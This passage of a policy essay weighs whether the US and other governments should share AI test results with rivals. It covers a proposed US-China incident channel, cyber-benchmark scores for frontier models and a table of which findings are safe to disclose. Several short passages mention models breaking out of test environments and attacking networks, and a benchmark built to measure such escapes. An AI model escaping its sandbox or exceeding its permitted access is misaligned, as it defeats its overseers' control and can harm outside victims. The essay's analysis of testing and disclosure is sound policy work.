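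In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later the talks were still due, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

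Bessent wanted each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. A government has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, so a rival might believe such a warning more readily than a boast about strength. To judge how serious the incident was, though, the rival might need logs or test results that the sender considers secret.

An incident channel also reports a problem only after it has happened. A capability evaluation can give earlier warning, and Bessent's plan to discuss assessment before deployment allows for that. The Treasury is one of the agencies that Trump told to develop the classified benchmark, so American negotiators should be better informed than the Soviet diplomats at the SALT talks, whose own military kept weapons data from them. But they could not share the benchmark's results with China unless someone with the authority to release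 them approved.

### Does secrecy make others less aware of the danger?

One argument for publishing test results is that rivals who misjudge what they are building take more risks, as in the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors. A Chinese developer that learns an American model broke out of a test has a reason to check its own models for the same fault. If the Americans keep the episode secret, the developer may discover the fault only when its own model escapes.

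Even when test results are published, the two governments may still draw different lessons from the same facts and fear different things. In his article, Chen treated the hacking ability of American models as a threat to Chinese infrastructure, and he listed the danger to China's political and ideological security first among six AI risks. A reader who shares his view might decide that China needs better defences, or that it needs its own Mythos.

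Secrecy also leaves warnings without evidence. When officials say only that AI will soon transform hacking, a company with a limited budget can reasonably wonder how much to spend and on what. The Zero Energy report gives the company details it can use, including the cost of an attack and the fact that the network followed many recommended practices. The company can also see the test's limits, such as the absence of human defenders, and decide how far they apply to its own systems.

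Private testers may be able to fill the gap. Irregular, a security company that evaluates frontier models, compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack and recover from failed steps.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
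| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra beat Zero Energy in every completed run but solved none of Irregular's elite challenges, so the British result does not mean that the model can now beat every target. The difficulty labels are imperfect, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

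Private tests are a less dependable substitute for government tests than they look. A developer decides which outsiders may test an unreleased model, and can choose different ones for the next model. Private companies also lack the security clearances and specialist knowledge that some tests require. Irregular can measure a model's hacking ability, but it could not replace the nuclear weapons experts who tested Claude in 2024.

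Another reply is that governments can warn only the people who need to know. Ding's model supports this, because in it a confidential warning was less likely than a public one to make a rival speed up. But a general-purpose hacking tool threatens nearly every organisation with a computer network, and a warning given to thousands of them would probably not stay secret for long.

Even well-informed defenders may struggle to respond. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. If Chismon is right, defenders need more time, so earlier notice is valuable, but it will not protect them on its own.

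Finally, published rankings may encourage racing, as some of the formal models predict for closely matched competitors. This is a good reason to be careful with headlines about who "dominates", but a weaker argument against reports such as the one on Zero Energy, in which UK AISI described a danger without ranking countries. A rival still learns from such a report that American AI models are powerful, but OpenAI had already advertised that.

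### What a government could safely tell a rival

The five kinds of finding differ greatly in what a rival could do with them. The table begins with the kind safest to share with a government such as China's.

| Finding | What the rival would gain | What a government could share |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour | Very little, unless the account explains how to cause it | A detailed account of what happened and how the testers noticed |
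| Comparative score | Nothing it could not measure itself, if the model is on sale; a view of the gap, if it is not | Scores for released models, but not the questions |
| Crossing of a danger threshold | Proof of what is possible, and a reason to copy or steal the model | The result and an outline of the evidence, once the main defenders have had time to prepare |
| Weakness in safeguards | A way to misuse the model until someone fixes it | The existence of the weakness early on, and the method only after a repair |
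| Operational detail | An attack it can use at once | Nothing until the software's maker has issued a fix |

Findings about unintended behaviour come first among the things to share, partly because the government that shares them benefits too. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and attacked foreign networks, American organisations might be among the victims. UK AISI's accounts of its own incident are public, so Chinese developers can already read them.

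Comparative scores would rank differently in risk for an unreleased model, because sharing its score would be riskier than announcing that a model already on sale had crossed a danger threshold.

Threshold findings are the hardest to classify, because the outcome in Ding's example depends on the rival's fears and hopes, which a government cannot directly observe. A government can reduce the risk by describing the danger in general terms and leaving out how the developer achieved the result.

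A government could also share a test instead of a result. UK AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, since 2024, and in March 2026 it released a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can break out of the isolated environments in which testers run them. Chinese developers can use both on their own unreleased models without showing anyone the scores. This avoids the problem of proof, because people tend to trust measurements they make themselves. But a developer can also train a model on a public test, and a realistic hacking range would be good practice for an attacker.

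### Losses so far and losses that people expect

Some drawbacks of American secrecy are already documented. Without full CAISI evaluations of recent American models, researchers cannot compare Britain's results with another government's and are less likely to catch errors like the wrong score in the o1 report. They have also lost CAISI's tests of propaganda in Chinese models. Smaller developers and allied governments have no official text of the review framework.

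The larger harms are still predictions. Nobody has shown that a rival misjudged a danger, or that an ally failed to stop an attack, because Washington withheld a test. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned in November 2026 of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. By then, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

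Even if attacks increase, it will be difficult to tell how much American secrecy contributed, because Britain's reports have covered many of the same models and OpenAI and Anthropic have issued their own warnings. Secrecy may have a larger effect in biology, where UK AISI withheld its 2024 findings on Claude and o1 and the American order of June 2026 requires no test.
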